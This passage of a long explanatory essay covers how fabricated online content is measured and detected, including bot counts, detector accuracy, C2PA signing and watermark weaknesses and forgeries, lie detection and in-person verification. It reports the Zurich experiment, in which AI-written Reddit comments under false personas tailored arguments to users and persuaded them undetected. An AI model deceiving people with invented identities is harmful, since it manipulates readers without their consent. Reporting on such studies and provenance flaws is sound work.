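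The security company Wiz inspected Moltbook's database. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that about 17,000 people owned the site's agents while Moltbook was advertising more than 1.6 million, or roughly 94 per owner. Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million accounts. If Moltbook's total included those, most of it came from one man's test. Nagli could also pose as any agent and rewrite any post, so a post on an agent's page did not show that the agent had written it.

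Acutus and Moltbook were exposed by data that their builders had carelessly left open, and the Nvidia accounts by their repetition. A more careful operator would avoid these mistakes, so the known cases are a poor guide to how many others exist or how good they are.

### What the counts count

Several measurements seem to show that fakes have already overrun the internet, but most of them measure something else.

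The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter links to a report that bots now make 57.4% of requests to a selection of websites hosted by Cloudflare, a large internet services company. Search engines and AI companies send huge numbers of these requests, which load web pages, only to read what is there, so the figure is very weak evidence of how many posts are fake.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, has found more than 3,700 AI-generated spam news sites, up from 277 in June 2023, according to Plagiarism Today. That thirteenfold rise is probably real, though its size depends partly on how thoroughly NewsGuard searched. The count also includes sites like Acutus that hardly anyone visits.

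In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that AI was writing about half of new articles. But among articles shown in Google's search results, it found that 86% were human-written. The AI share is lower still in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Jenna Russell and colleagues ran the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles and rated about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated.

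These figures all measure synthetic text, much of which may be accurate. Nobody seems to have measured what share of ordinary posts about AI is fabricated.

In *How Nigeria-Based Operators Infiltrated Authentic US Conversations*, Cyabra judged 25% of the accounts in one discussion of US-Nigeria relations to be fake. Cyabra sells software that finds fake accounts, and it published this example because it was alarming, so the share in the average discussion is presumably lower. While looking into posts against data centres, X uncovered a suspected Chinese bot farm of around 200,000 accounts, but it singled out only 200 of them, according to Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*.

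Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, has given a much higher estimate, that half of widely viewed content is fake. That could be true of some feeds, such as video clips in the first hours of a war, but it looks too high for widely viewed content as a whole. Farid sees an unusual sample, because people send him things they already doubt. When the video company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account in 2025 and watched the first 500 short videos it was offered, it judged 21% to be AI-generated. Many AI videos are also cartoons or jokes that don't pretend to show real events. Video generators have improved since 2025, so the share of AI videos may have grown.

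In September 2025, Sam Altman was reading posts by programmers who said they had switched to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He wrote on X, "i assume its all fake/bots", even though he knew from the company's own figures that Codex was growing fast and the trend was real. He guessed that real people had picked up the verbal habits of chatbots, that heavy users of social media had come to sound alike, that platforms rewarded whatever got a reaction, and that there were probably some bots as well. Altman has a stake in the subject, since he co-founded a company that sells a way of proving one is human. His remark is still useful because he is one of the few readers who could check such a suspicion against the facts, and his was wrong on the main point.

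### How well people and software can tell

Most people are poor at recognising synthetic content. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 papers on deepfake detection, with some 86,000 participants, and found an overall accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%. For video it was 57%. In 2025, Microsoft published the results of an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images one at a time and were right 62% of the time. Microsoft said its own detection software was right more than 95% of the time on the same task.

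People also struggle to tell AI from humans in conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI model at once and then pick the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

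Practice helps people recognise AI-generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer gave readers 300 articles, half of them written by AI. People who seldom used chatbots did about as well as chance. The majority vote of five heavy users was right on 299 of the 300, even though some of the AI articles had been reworded to escape detection. These users noticed favourite words and formulaic structure, as well as vaguer qualities such as a lack of originality. This is strong evidence that some people can tell. But whole articles give a reader far more evidence than a two-sentence post, and the models have improved since the study.

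Detection software has a mixed record. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago compared several text detectors in 2025 and found that Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages, which supports Johnston's trust in it. Detectors of fake images and video do worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), by Nuria Chandra and colleagues, tested them on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, and the scores of the best freely available detectors fell by about half compared with older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as trained forensic analysts.

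Chatbots are unreliable at identifying AI-made content, though many people use them for it. In January 2026 NewsGuard asked three chatbots about videos made with Sora, a video generator from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, after removing the visible watermark. Grok failed to recognise 95% of the videos as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%.

### The Zurich experiment

Most of these tests warn people that some of what they see is fake. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment without a warning. They used AI models to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the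 original poster's age, sex and politics from their posting history, so that they could tailor the argument to that person.

On this forum, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft, their AI-written comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones, and no user said they suspected AI had written them. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the researchers decided not to publish.

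This is better evidence that readers cannot spot fabricated people than any quiz would be, because the readers were behaving normally. Still, the draft probably overstates the result. The forum's rules discourage users from accusing one another of bad faith, so some may have had doubts and kept quiet. A researcher also checked each comment before it was posted, which a spammer with thousands of accounts would not do. And Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts itself. As on Moltbook, the platform has data on how accounts behave that readers lack.

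### Why a good detector can still mislead

Suppose a detector catches 95% of fabricated posts and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. How much to trust its results depends on what share of the posts it checks are fabricated.

| Fabricated share | Fabricated posts flagged | Genuine posts flagged | Chance that a flagged post is fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
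| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |

If only 1% of posts are fabricated, five out of six flags from a detector that most people would call 95% accurate are false alarms. A reader who trusted it would mostly accuse honest people. The share of correct flags rises quickly as false alarms become rarer. If the detector wrongly flagged one genuine post in 1,000, as the best text detectors may do on long passages, about 91% of its flags would be right, even with only 1% of posts fabricated.

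The calculation also explains why Johnston was right to take Pangram's result on Michael Chen's email seriously. The email came from a generic address, in the name of a reporter nobody could find, so it was already likely that something was wrong before he ran the detector. Results would be much less reliable if the same software were run on every post in a feed.

However, detectors test for synthetic content, while the table assumes that they can find fabricated content. A detector might flag Altman's programmers who write like chatbots, but it might miss the human who fooled Karpathy.

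### A measurement that would settle it

The dispute is about what people see, so a good study would sample views instead of posts. Researchers would randomly draw about 2,000 views of posts about AI from several platforms, which would make a post with a million views far more likely to come up than one with ten. If 5% of views went to fabricated posts, the estimate from a sample of that size would usually be within about one percentage point of that figure.

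Finding out which posts are fabricated would be the expensive part. Detectors could help, because an error rate that ruins individual verdicts does much less damage to an average, provided someone knows what the error rate is. If a detector flags a share f of the sample, catches a share s of the fabricated posts and wrongly flags a share e of the genuine ones, then

fabricated share = (f − e) / (s − e)

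If the detector in the table flagged 10% of posts in a sample, the estimated fabricated share would be (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 5.6%. If it flagged 5%, the estimate would be zero, since false alarms alone would produce that many. But researchers would first have to measure s and e on posts whose origin is certain. To do that, they would have to contact many of the authors and see the platform's own records of who controls which accounts, as Wiz did with Moltbook. Platforms have rarely allowed outsiders this kind of access.

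The researchers would then show the same posts to ordinary readers, with the usual account names and replies, and record how often they believed the fabricated posts and doubted the genuine ones. If half of views went to fabricated posts and readers did no better than chance, the strict response of ignoring everything would be close to right. If the share were 2%, someone who ignored everything would miss 49 genuine posts for each fabricated one they avoided, which would make sense only if believing a fake were very harmful. The results may well differ between kinds of post, and a low average could hide a high rate among anonymous accusations and screenshots of startling AI behaviour, so the study should report those separately.

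## How signed records and watermarks hold up in use

A record attached to a picture when someone makes it could spare readers from judging the picture by eye. This works only if the record reaches readers intact and forgers can't easily get one. Journalists and security researchers have tested both conditions since 2025, with mixed results.

### What happens after upload

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials, and posted it on eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube gave any hint that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to find it. Google replied that adoption would take time. Andrew Jenks, who chairs C2PA and co-wrote Microsoft's study, said the industry had to keep improving its methods.

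In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts with AI images and videos on five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own AI tools. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading backer of C2PA, replied that many platforms read the signed records but sometimes use them only internally. He expected more platforms to show them to users within months.

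He was partly right. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September and checked for automatic labels a day later.

| Date of test | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1 video on 8 platforms | 1 of 8 |
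| October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 33% |
| March 2026 | Over 200 files on 5 platforms | 14% (Instagram) to 67% (LinkedIn and Pinterest) |
| September 2026 | 17 files on 4 platforms, 59 uploads in all | 61% |

The tests used different AI tools and platforms, so the table doesn't show a clean trend. But Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in March and 14 of 17 uploads in September, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

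Some of the failures had mundane causes. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, found that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed pictures from Meta's AI because they did not check the field where Meta puts its notice. Pinterest could read OpenAI's C2PA records but not Google's. Engineers can fix such problems quickly once a company makes them a priority.

Platforms label a smaller share of the deepfakes people actually post than they did in the upload tests. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched the four platforms for words such as "flood" and "war", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform's label. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be 14 percentage points higher or lower. They also counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the best fakes. Still, one would expect a lower rate if people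 who want to deceive remove the marks or choose tools that don't add any.

According to C2PA's own security document, the standard offers no protection against someone removing a manifest completely, so its defenders can fairly say they never promised to prevent this. People can also remove a manifest by accident. The Decoder found that one ordinary way of saving a Sora video kept its credentials and another lost them.

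Watermarks are supposed to cover this gap, and they did in the September test. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded the files they had uploaded, most of the original records were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools still recognised their signals. By then, OpenAI and the video company Runway were also using Google's SynthID. Google has since opened its detector to the public worldwide, in English, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、AIコンテンツ識別ツール「SynthID Detector」一般提供* (2026). A year earlier, the Post had complained that no such tool was available.

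Watermarks help much more with marking AI content than with proving what is real. If a platform strips the manifest from an AI image, the watermark may still identify it. A photograph from a signing camera usually has no watermark, so stripping its manifest leaves it looking like any other file. If a platform reads the manifest, adds a label and then deletes the manifest, readers have to trust the platform because they can't check the manifest themselves.

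### Valid signatures on false pictures

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera, in what it called a beta version. Within days the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. As PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* explains, the camera could combine several exposures into one picture without checking that it had taken them all. Horshack didn't need to break the cryptography. He supplied one exposure from a second camera that had no signing, and took the other on the Z6 III with the lens cap on. A few weeks later he got a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

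Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued, so that software would stop trusting them. Some checking sites still accepted the pug image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that the checking tools could look up whether a certificate had been revoked but didn't do so by default. When Horshack turned the check on, his fakes failed. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

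Revocation also harms honest users. Nikon told its customers that they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance, and this presumably included everyone who had photographed something real.

Nikon's flaw was specific to one feature of one camera, but phones have had flaws too. The Pixel 10's camera app has the highest security rating that C2PA currently defines, as Lynch and Hanna (2025) of Google announced at its launch. A reporter for Android Authority tried some basic ways of faking the app's records, and all of them failed. A year later, Buchanan (2026) showed in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that someone with the right skills could make the app certify an AI-generated image as an unedited photograph.

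These results matter because so few honest people sign their pictures. If 5% of honest photographers and 0.1% of forgers sign, a signature multiplies the odds that a picture is genuine by 50. If 5% of forgers sign, a signature doesn't change the odds, and if 10% do, it halves them. Most forgers don't sign their pictures today, but they would have more reason to if readers began to rely on signatures.

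The best defense is to move the signing closer to the camera's sensor, as Apple has done with Reference Image. Buchanan, writing before its launch, expected Apple to have a significant advantage because it controls both hardware and software. Attackers might then photograph screens instead, which no signature can prevent.

### Faults in the standard itself

The most thorough criticism is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026). The team, which includes a researcher at the US National Security Agency, studied the specifications, several checking tools and the programme that certifies products. They also used formal methods, describing a protocol mathematically and searching for ways an attacker could make the parties disagree.

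1. Revocation. The specifications make it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. Months after Nikon's withdrawal, one approved checker called a fake from its camera valid and another called it invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.
2. Time. An outside service can sign the time at which it saw a file's signature. But nothing in the signed record refers back to that time, so an attacker can replace it with another one, and checkers will display the new date without a warning.
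3. Disagreement. Approved checkers sometimes give opposite answers about the same file, including whether AI made it.
4. Unprotected parts. The standard lets a camera leave some of the file outside the signature, for example so that a photographer can later delete the location. The team changed the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, and a checker from ProofMode, the project that grew out of WITNESS's early work, displayed the false one.
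5. Expiry. A picture from a trial by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.
6. Certification. C2PA approves products largely on the basis of what their makers report, without testing them or reading their code.

The team concludes that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. They say it fails all five security goals they considered. This is less serious than it sounds, because C2PA is meant to meet only two of them, which are that checkers will detect changes to the record and to the protected parts of the file. The team added the other three, such as agreement between checkers, because they consider them essential. But the revocation problem undermines C2PA's own two goals as well, since a forger with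 a compromised key can sign anything.

C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. When a checker asks a certificate's issuer whether the certificate is still valid, the issuer may learn that someone is looking at a picture from that signer. The checker could avoid this by downloading a list of all revoked certificates and searching it privately. The specifications forbid such lists, but Golaszewski and colleagues want C2PA to allow them.

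C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply, but according to the team, version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions. The team says version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. In October, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) showed that the unprotected parts of a file could still mislead checkers. It included a picture of winning lottery numbers that a public checker dated to several hours before the draw.

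### When the record and the watermark disagree

A file can also pass two checks whose results contradict each other. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026), in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, generated 500 AI images and put a hidden watermark in each. They signed the images with a manifest that recorded only that someone had edited them in a photo program. The manifest was valid because C2PA does not require a signer to disclose that AI made a picture. Software that read only the manifest would classify each image as an edited picture, even though the watermark identified it as AI-generated.

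Nemecek and colleagues propose checking both the signed record and the watermark and comparing the results. Their watermark carries 256 bits, and they count it as present if the decoder recovers at least 192 of them (75%) correctly. An unmarked picture should match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is eight standard deviations above that, so false alarms should be extremely rare. The joint check correctly classified all 3,500 images in a test, including some that they had compressed, cropped or processed to imitate a screenshot.

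This is an easy improvement, and platforms should adopt it. But the check could still miss some of these fakes in use, despite its perfect score in this test. The researchers knew which watermark to look for, while a platform would need decoders from many companies. They also signed with their own self-made certificate, which would not appear on C2PA's trust list. A real attacker would need an approved signing program, but it would be enough to find one that lets users edit AI images without recording where the images came from.

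An attacker could also remove the watermark first. Young and colleagues cite recent methods that remove watermarks almost perfectly with little loss of quality. Nemecek and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. They also mention attacks that copy a watermark from one picture to another, which could make a real photograph look synthetic.

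Most people who post AI images are not sophisticated attackers. NewsGuard removed the watermarks, presumably the visible ones, from five images made with Google's generator, and Gemini still recognised all five as AI-made. Finding a watermark is therefore fairly good evidence that AI made at least part of a picture, but finding none is only weak evidence that AI wasn't used, because many generators add no suitable mark. An earlier survey led by Bram Rijsbosch, which Nemecek and colleagues cite, found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. Those figures should rise now that European law requires marking.

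### Accurate notes, false impressions

Even a signed record that works as designed can mislead. Suppose someone photographs a police officer hitting a protester. A person who wants to discredit the picture uses an AI editing tool to remove a piece of litter from a copy. The tool signs the new file with an accurate note that AI changed part of it. A platform detects the note and puts an AI label under the picture, and many viewers conclude that the officer never hit anyone.

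Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack because it makes authentic content look synthetic. In a variation they describe, the attacker leaves the photograph unaltered and uses AI to make a close imitation of it. A detector correctly identifies the imitation as synthetic, and the attacker presents that result as evidence against the original's authenticity.

Young and colleagues recommend a fuller display that shows the original and the edited area. This would work for someone who stops to look, but platforms have little room for it in a feed. YouTube and Instagram put some of their AI labels only in a description that viewers have to click to see, and a small map of the edits would probably end up there too.

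Labels can also be wrong without any attacker. Photographers complained that Meta was labelling their real pictures as made by AI, because Photoshop had automatically recorded their edits. The Verge reports that Meta changed its label to the vaguer "AI Info", which was fairer to the photographers but gave viewers less information. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found only two platforms that let users appeal a label, Pinterest and Vimeo. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its own detection system applied, though not those based on more reliable signals.

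Labels can also mislead people about unlabeled pictures. Google (2025) cites research on an "implied truth effect", in which people who see labels on some AI content wrongly assume everything else is real. If platforms label a third of the deepfakes about wars and floods, the other two-thirds may become more convincing. This is one reason Google's Pixel 10 attaches a record to every photo its camera app takes, not only those AI has altered.

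### People who cannot sign, or dare not

The people with the most important pictures may be the least able to sign them. The best signing tools currently come with expensive new phones, and even a witness whose phone can sign may have no internet connection to reach a signing service. Young and colleagues want companies to make secure signing widely available on devices that work offline.

Other witnesses own the right equipment but could put themselves in danger by using it. Masnick (2026), who writes for Techdirt, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report on privacy. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software that supports C2PA because her foreign distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing, without using AI, and wants to pass it anonymously to investigative reporters. If the software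 has written her details into the file, the record meant to protect her work could expose her.

The case is imaginary, and WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI. The problem it describes is still serious, because the filmmaker may not know what her software records. She could strip the manifest before sending the file, but then she would lose the proof that her footage is real.

Privacy-protecting signatures could spare her that choice. They show that an approved device took a picture without identifying it. One method uses a new key for every picture, so that no two signatures match. Lynch and Hanna say that Google designed the Pixel's system so that nobody can link its pictures to one another or to the person who took them. Apple gives every reference image the same signature for a similar reason.

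If signatures are anonymous and nobody can tell which pictures came from the same phone, nobody can withdraw trust from one forger's phone without affecting other people's. Apple avoids this by keeping the power to revoke images from a suspect sensor, but photographers then have to trust Apple. An anonymous signature also doesn't hide what is in the picture. If only three people were in the room, their employer can work out who was filming from the picture itself.

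### How much a missing record could tell readers

Most of the faults described so far have known fixes. Platforms can keep manifests and read every common format. Checkers can look for revoked certificates by default, compare manifests with watermarks, and give consistent results. C2PA can tie the signed time to the rest of the record. Protecting a signing device from its owner is harder, but companies can make the protection slow and expensive to defeat.

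A missing record is uninformative while most genuine pictures lack one. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, describes a feature that shows Android users the history of pictures people send them. When a file has no credentials, the feature has no history to show, and the picture may be a fake, an old family photograph or one a friend took that morning.

How strongly a missing record suggests forgery depends on a, the share of honest photographers who sign, and k, the share of their records that survive until a reader sees the picture. An honest picture arrives without a record with probability 1 − ak. If almost no forger can sign, that is also roughly the likelihood ratio (honest to forged) for finding no record.

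| Honest photographers who sign (a) | Records that survive (k) | Ratio for finding no record |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.55 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.10 |

Even if nine in ten photographers signed their pictures, a missing record would be almost no evidence of a fake while platforms stripped most records. About 95% of honest photographers would have to sign, and about 95% of their records survive, before a missing record cut the odds that a picture is genuine by a factor of ten. That will take many years, because people keep their phones for a long time and old pictures were not signed when they were taken.

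A single publisher could make a missing signature grounds for suspicion much sooner. In October 2026 the British government said it was trying out C2PA records on some of its own content. If it signed everything it published, and readers could easily check the official copy, an unsigned video of a minister's announcement would be suspicious immediately. AI companies could do the same with their announcements and test reports. That would help with false claims about what a company has said, but not with leaks, which no company will sign.

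Audits so far have mostly checked whether platforms label AI content. Researchers could test whether signing can also prove what is real by posting 1,000 signed photographs from ordinary phones on the main platforms and counting how many a stranger can still verify. Ideally they would start in January 2027, when California's law will begin requiring large platforms to preserve such records where feasible. People would have good reason to rely on a signature as evidence of where a picture came from if 900 of the photographs could still be verified, every approved checker rejected the fake pug picture signed by a Nikon camera, and a public contest with a large prize produced no forgeries from current phones. If platforms still stripped most of the records a year after the requirement began, or if anyone could forge a signature at home, signed photographs would be better treated as a tool for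 newsrooms and courts, which can obtain the original file and question the person who took it.

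## What meeting in person settles and what it leaves open

Someone who attends an event doesn't need a signature or a checking tool to know that it happened. But people usually go to a meeting or demonstration to find out something more, such as whether a robot works by itself or a researcher's results are real, and being there may tell them little about that.

### What presence shows

Talking to someone in person shows that they exist and that they are the one speaking. Watching an event in person shows that something happened in front of you. You would almost never have these experiences if nobody were there or nothing had happened, so they are very strong evidence.

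Meeting someone in person doesn't establish their name, which requires a document or a mutual acquaintance. The words may not be the speaker's own, since a job candidate could be wearing an earpiece. A meeting also doesn't show that the speaker is honest or knows the subject. An engineer might sincerely describe a safety test she misunderstood, and nothing in her manner would reveal the mistake.

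Meeting in person limits how many people one liar can pretend to be. Betts (2026), in *Who goes there?*, quotes the researcher Judith Donath, who wrote in 1998 that the norm in the physical world is "one body, one identity". The network that defended Nvidia on X had more than 400 apparent members. Hiring 400 actors to appear in person would have cost its operators far more than running the accounts.

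### Judging honesty face to face

Many people trust a meeting because they expect to notice if the other person is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 research reports in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were telling the truth. They recognised 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. The paper is the main source for the 54% overall accuracy that legal scholars cite.

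The judges believed 61% of true statements and 53% of lies, so the likelihood ratio for the feeling that someone is honest is 0.61 / 0.53, or about 1.15. A person who starts out 50% sure that a stranger is telling the truth, and comes away convinced, should only raise that estimate to about 53.5%.

Taking part in a conversation doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In controlled experiments, the liar's conversation partner and an onlooker were about equally accurate, but the partner was more inclined to believe the liar. Across all the studies, people accepted 65% of what someone told them directly, while onlookers accepted 56%. Bond and DePaulo think people are reluctant to treat the person in front of them as a liar. Police officers, judges and other professionals did no better than anyone else on the same statements. Having seen the speaker before raised accuracy from 52% to 56%.

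Bond and DePaulo report that accuracy at detecting lies also stayed within a few points of 50% in studies of high-stakes lies and of people who had known each other for a long time. They say this in reply to the common objection that students telling small lies in a laboratory are a poor guide to serious fraud.

Newer work gives no more reason to trust appearances. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection*, gave 246 people short accounts of bad experiences, some true and some invented, as video, sound or a transcript. Participants recognised 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the invented ones, and the format made no significant difference. *Listen closely* (University of Portsmouth, 2025) describes an experiment with 120 people in which those who only heard a mock suspect were right 61.7% of the time, while those who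 could also see him were right 35% of the time. The second figure is worse than guessing, perhaps because these particular suspects had misleading mannerisms, so the result needs repeating.

Both experiments used recordings, so they tested the value of seeing a speaker, not of meeting one. An older experiment, *Effects of Veracity, Modality, and Sanctioning on Credibility Assessment*, compared the two more directly. Its 243 participants played a trivia game with a partner who secretly worked for the researchers and encouraged them to cheat. Professional interviewers then questioned the participants in person or by video. The interviewers judged honesty more accurately in person, although their overall accuracy ranged only from 45% to 67%. They also got confessions from 58% of the liars who had the experimenter's permission to lie and 79% of those who did not.

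This suggests that meeting has some value, much of it from asking questions. Meeting may also prevent some lies. In experiments where one player could profit by misleading another, people were more honest face to face than through an intermediary. But people mostly uncover lies in other ways. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked 202 students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie, the students most often mentioned information from other people or physical evidence, and the discovery often took days or longer. The students could only describe lies they had discovered.

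### The return to the room

Employers have gone furthest in requiring people to turn up. Axios' *Companies embrace in-person interviews to dodge the chatbots* (2025) reports that Google, Cisco and McKinsey have brought back some face-to-face interviews. A recruitment firm in Dallas estimated that requests for them among its clients had risen from 5% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. A broader Gartner survey, cited in Okoone's *AI-enabled cheating in virtual interviews drives a return to in-person hiring*, found that 72.4% of recruiting leaders "lean toward" in-person interviews, though that may not mean they hold them. The large companies are also keeping video interviews. *Major Companies Including Google and McKinsey Are Bringing Back In-Person Job Interviews* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Google requires at least one round in person and McKinsey asks managers to schedule at least one in-person meeting.

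These employers mainly want to see whether a candidate can solve a problem without a chatbot giving them answers off-screen. Meeting in person suits this purpose well because the interviewer watches the work and doesn't have to judge anyone's honesty. With a remote interview, the employer may discover the cheating only after hiring. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Tech hiring* (2025) describes a company that dismissed an engineer after two weeks, when it learned that the engineer had used AI to cheat in a remote interview.

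Some examiners are returning to in-person tests for the same reason. In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which has more than 500,000 students, said it would stop offering remote exams from March 2026 except in special circumstances. Its chief executive said cheating had become too sophisticated for its safeguards. Handwritten exams have also returned to American universities. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that sales of "blue books", the booklets used for these exams, had risen by more than 30% that school year at Texas A&M and by 80% over two academic years at the University of California, Berkeley.

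Oral exams don't have to be in person. At the end of 2025, Panos Ipeirotis of New York University had an AI voice agent question 36 students about their own coursework for about 25 minutes each, at a total cost of $15. In a survey afterwards, 70% of the students agreed that the exam tested what they really understood, though 83% found it more stressful than a written one. The exam tested understanding mainly through follow-up questions, but a human in the room would still have made it harder for a student to get help.

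Employers also have reason to meet candidates in person to verify their identity. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 revealed that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity and an AI-altered photograph. He had passed four video interviews. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that North Korean workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies through similar schemes. Gartner projects that one in four candidate profiles will be fake by 2028, according to SHRM's *Quick Hits August 25*, but that figure probably includes many profiles that would never reach an interview.

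### The video meeting in Hong Kong

A live video call feels almost like a meeting, and the fraud that Ferrara describes exploited this. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer and requested a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but a video call removed those doubts because the other participants looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers, worth about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office.

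According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters had prepared the videos in advance. They asked the employee to introduce himself, gave him orders and ended the call abruptly, without any real conversation. An unexpected question might have exposed them, but that defence is weaker now because software can alter a face and voice during a live conversation.

Meeting in person would have stopped this fraud, but so would calling the finance chief on a number the employee already had. The call is much easier, and it works because the fraudsters didn't control that number. However, it only helps with people one already knows how to reach. In *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact*, Schellmann and Kshirsagar (2026) ask how a reporter can be confident that an unfamiliar expert or eyewitness on Zoom or the phone is who they say they are. Sometimes the reporter may have to meet them in person.

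### Robots at a party

In-person evidence is less reliable for claims about AI, because people in the room often can't see what matters. In October 2024, guests at a Tesla event in Burbank, California, met the company's humanoid Optimus robots. The robots served drinks, posed for photographs and played rock, paper, scissors. Elon Musk told the audience that Optimus would be "the biggest product ever of any kind".

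*Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, cites unnamed people who said that employees elsewhere were overseeing many of these interactions and controlling some of what the robots did. Better evidence soon came from inside the company, when the Optimus engineer Milan Kovac wrote that "of course they were human assisted to some extent", according to Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024).

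Meeting the robots in person showed the guests, more reliably than a video could have, that the machines were real and could walk through a crowd and hold a cup. A Morgan Stanley analyst called the event a demonstration of "degrees of freedom and agility", which seems fair. But seeing a robot serve a drink was weak evidence of autonomy, because an autonomous robot and one controlled by a skilled operator can look the same from a metre away.

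Guests could also ask the robots whether humans were controlling them. One replied, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*). Several people told Quartz that they learned during the event that the robots were remotely controlled. But at least one investor was too amazed to ask and believed that Musk's chatbot Grok was speaking through the robot.

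A better test would have been to let an outsider choose a few tasks and then cut the robot's radio link. The week after the event, Tesla said in a video that Optimus could explore unfamiliar spaces using neural networks "running on its computer". A robot that works this way should keep walking when the link is cut, even if it can no longer chat. Visiting the room where the operators sat would have settled the question even faster.

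The doubts returned in December 2025, when an Optimus robot at a Tesla event in Miami knocked over some water bottles, raised both hands to its head and fell backwards. Some viewers thought it was copying an operator who was pulling off a headset. Quiroz-Gutierrez says that nobody outside Tesla knows what happened. Tesla has trained its robots with workers in motion-capture suits and headsets, so an autonomous robot might conceivably have learned the gesture from them. The gesture became public through a video on Reddit, which people far from Miami could replay.

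### The student and the economists

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described the effects of giving an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists at a large, unnamed American company. They supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, with most of the benefit going to the best scientists.

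The economists who praised the paper knew its author personally. David Autor had heard the idea from him months earlier, and Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize that year, attended his first talk on it. Dugan and Lahart write in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that about two dozen students and professors were there and that he seemed confident. The paper was well received at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it to Congress.

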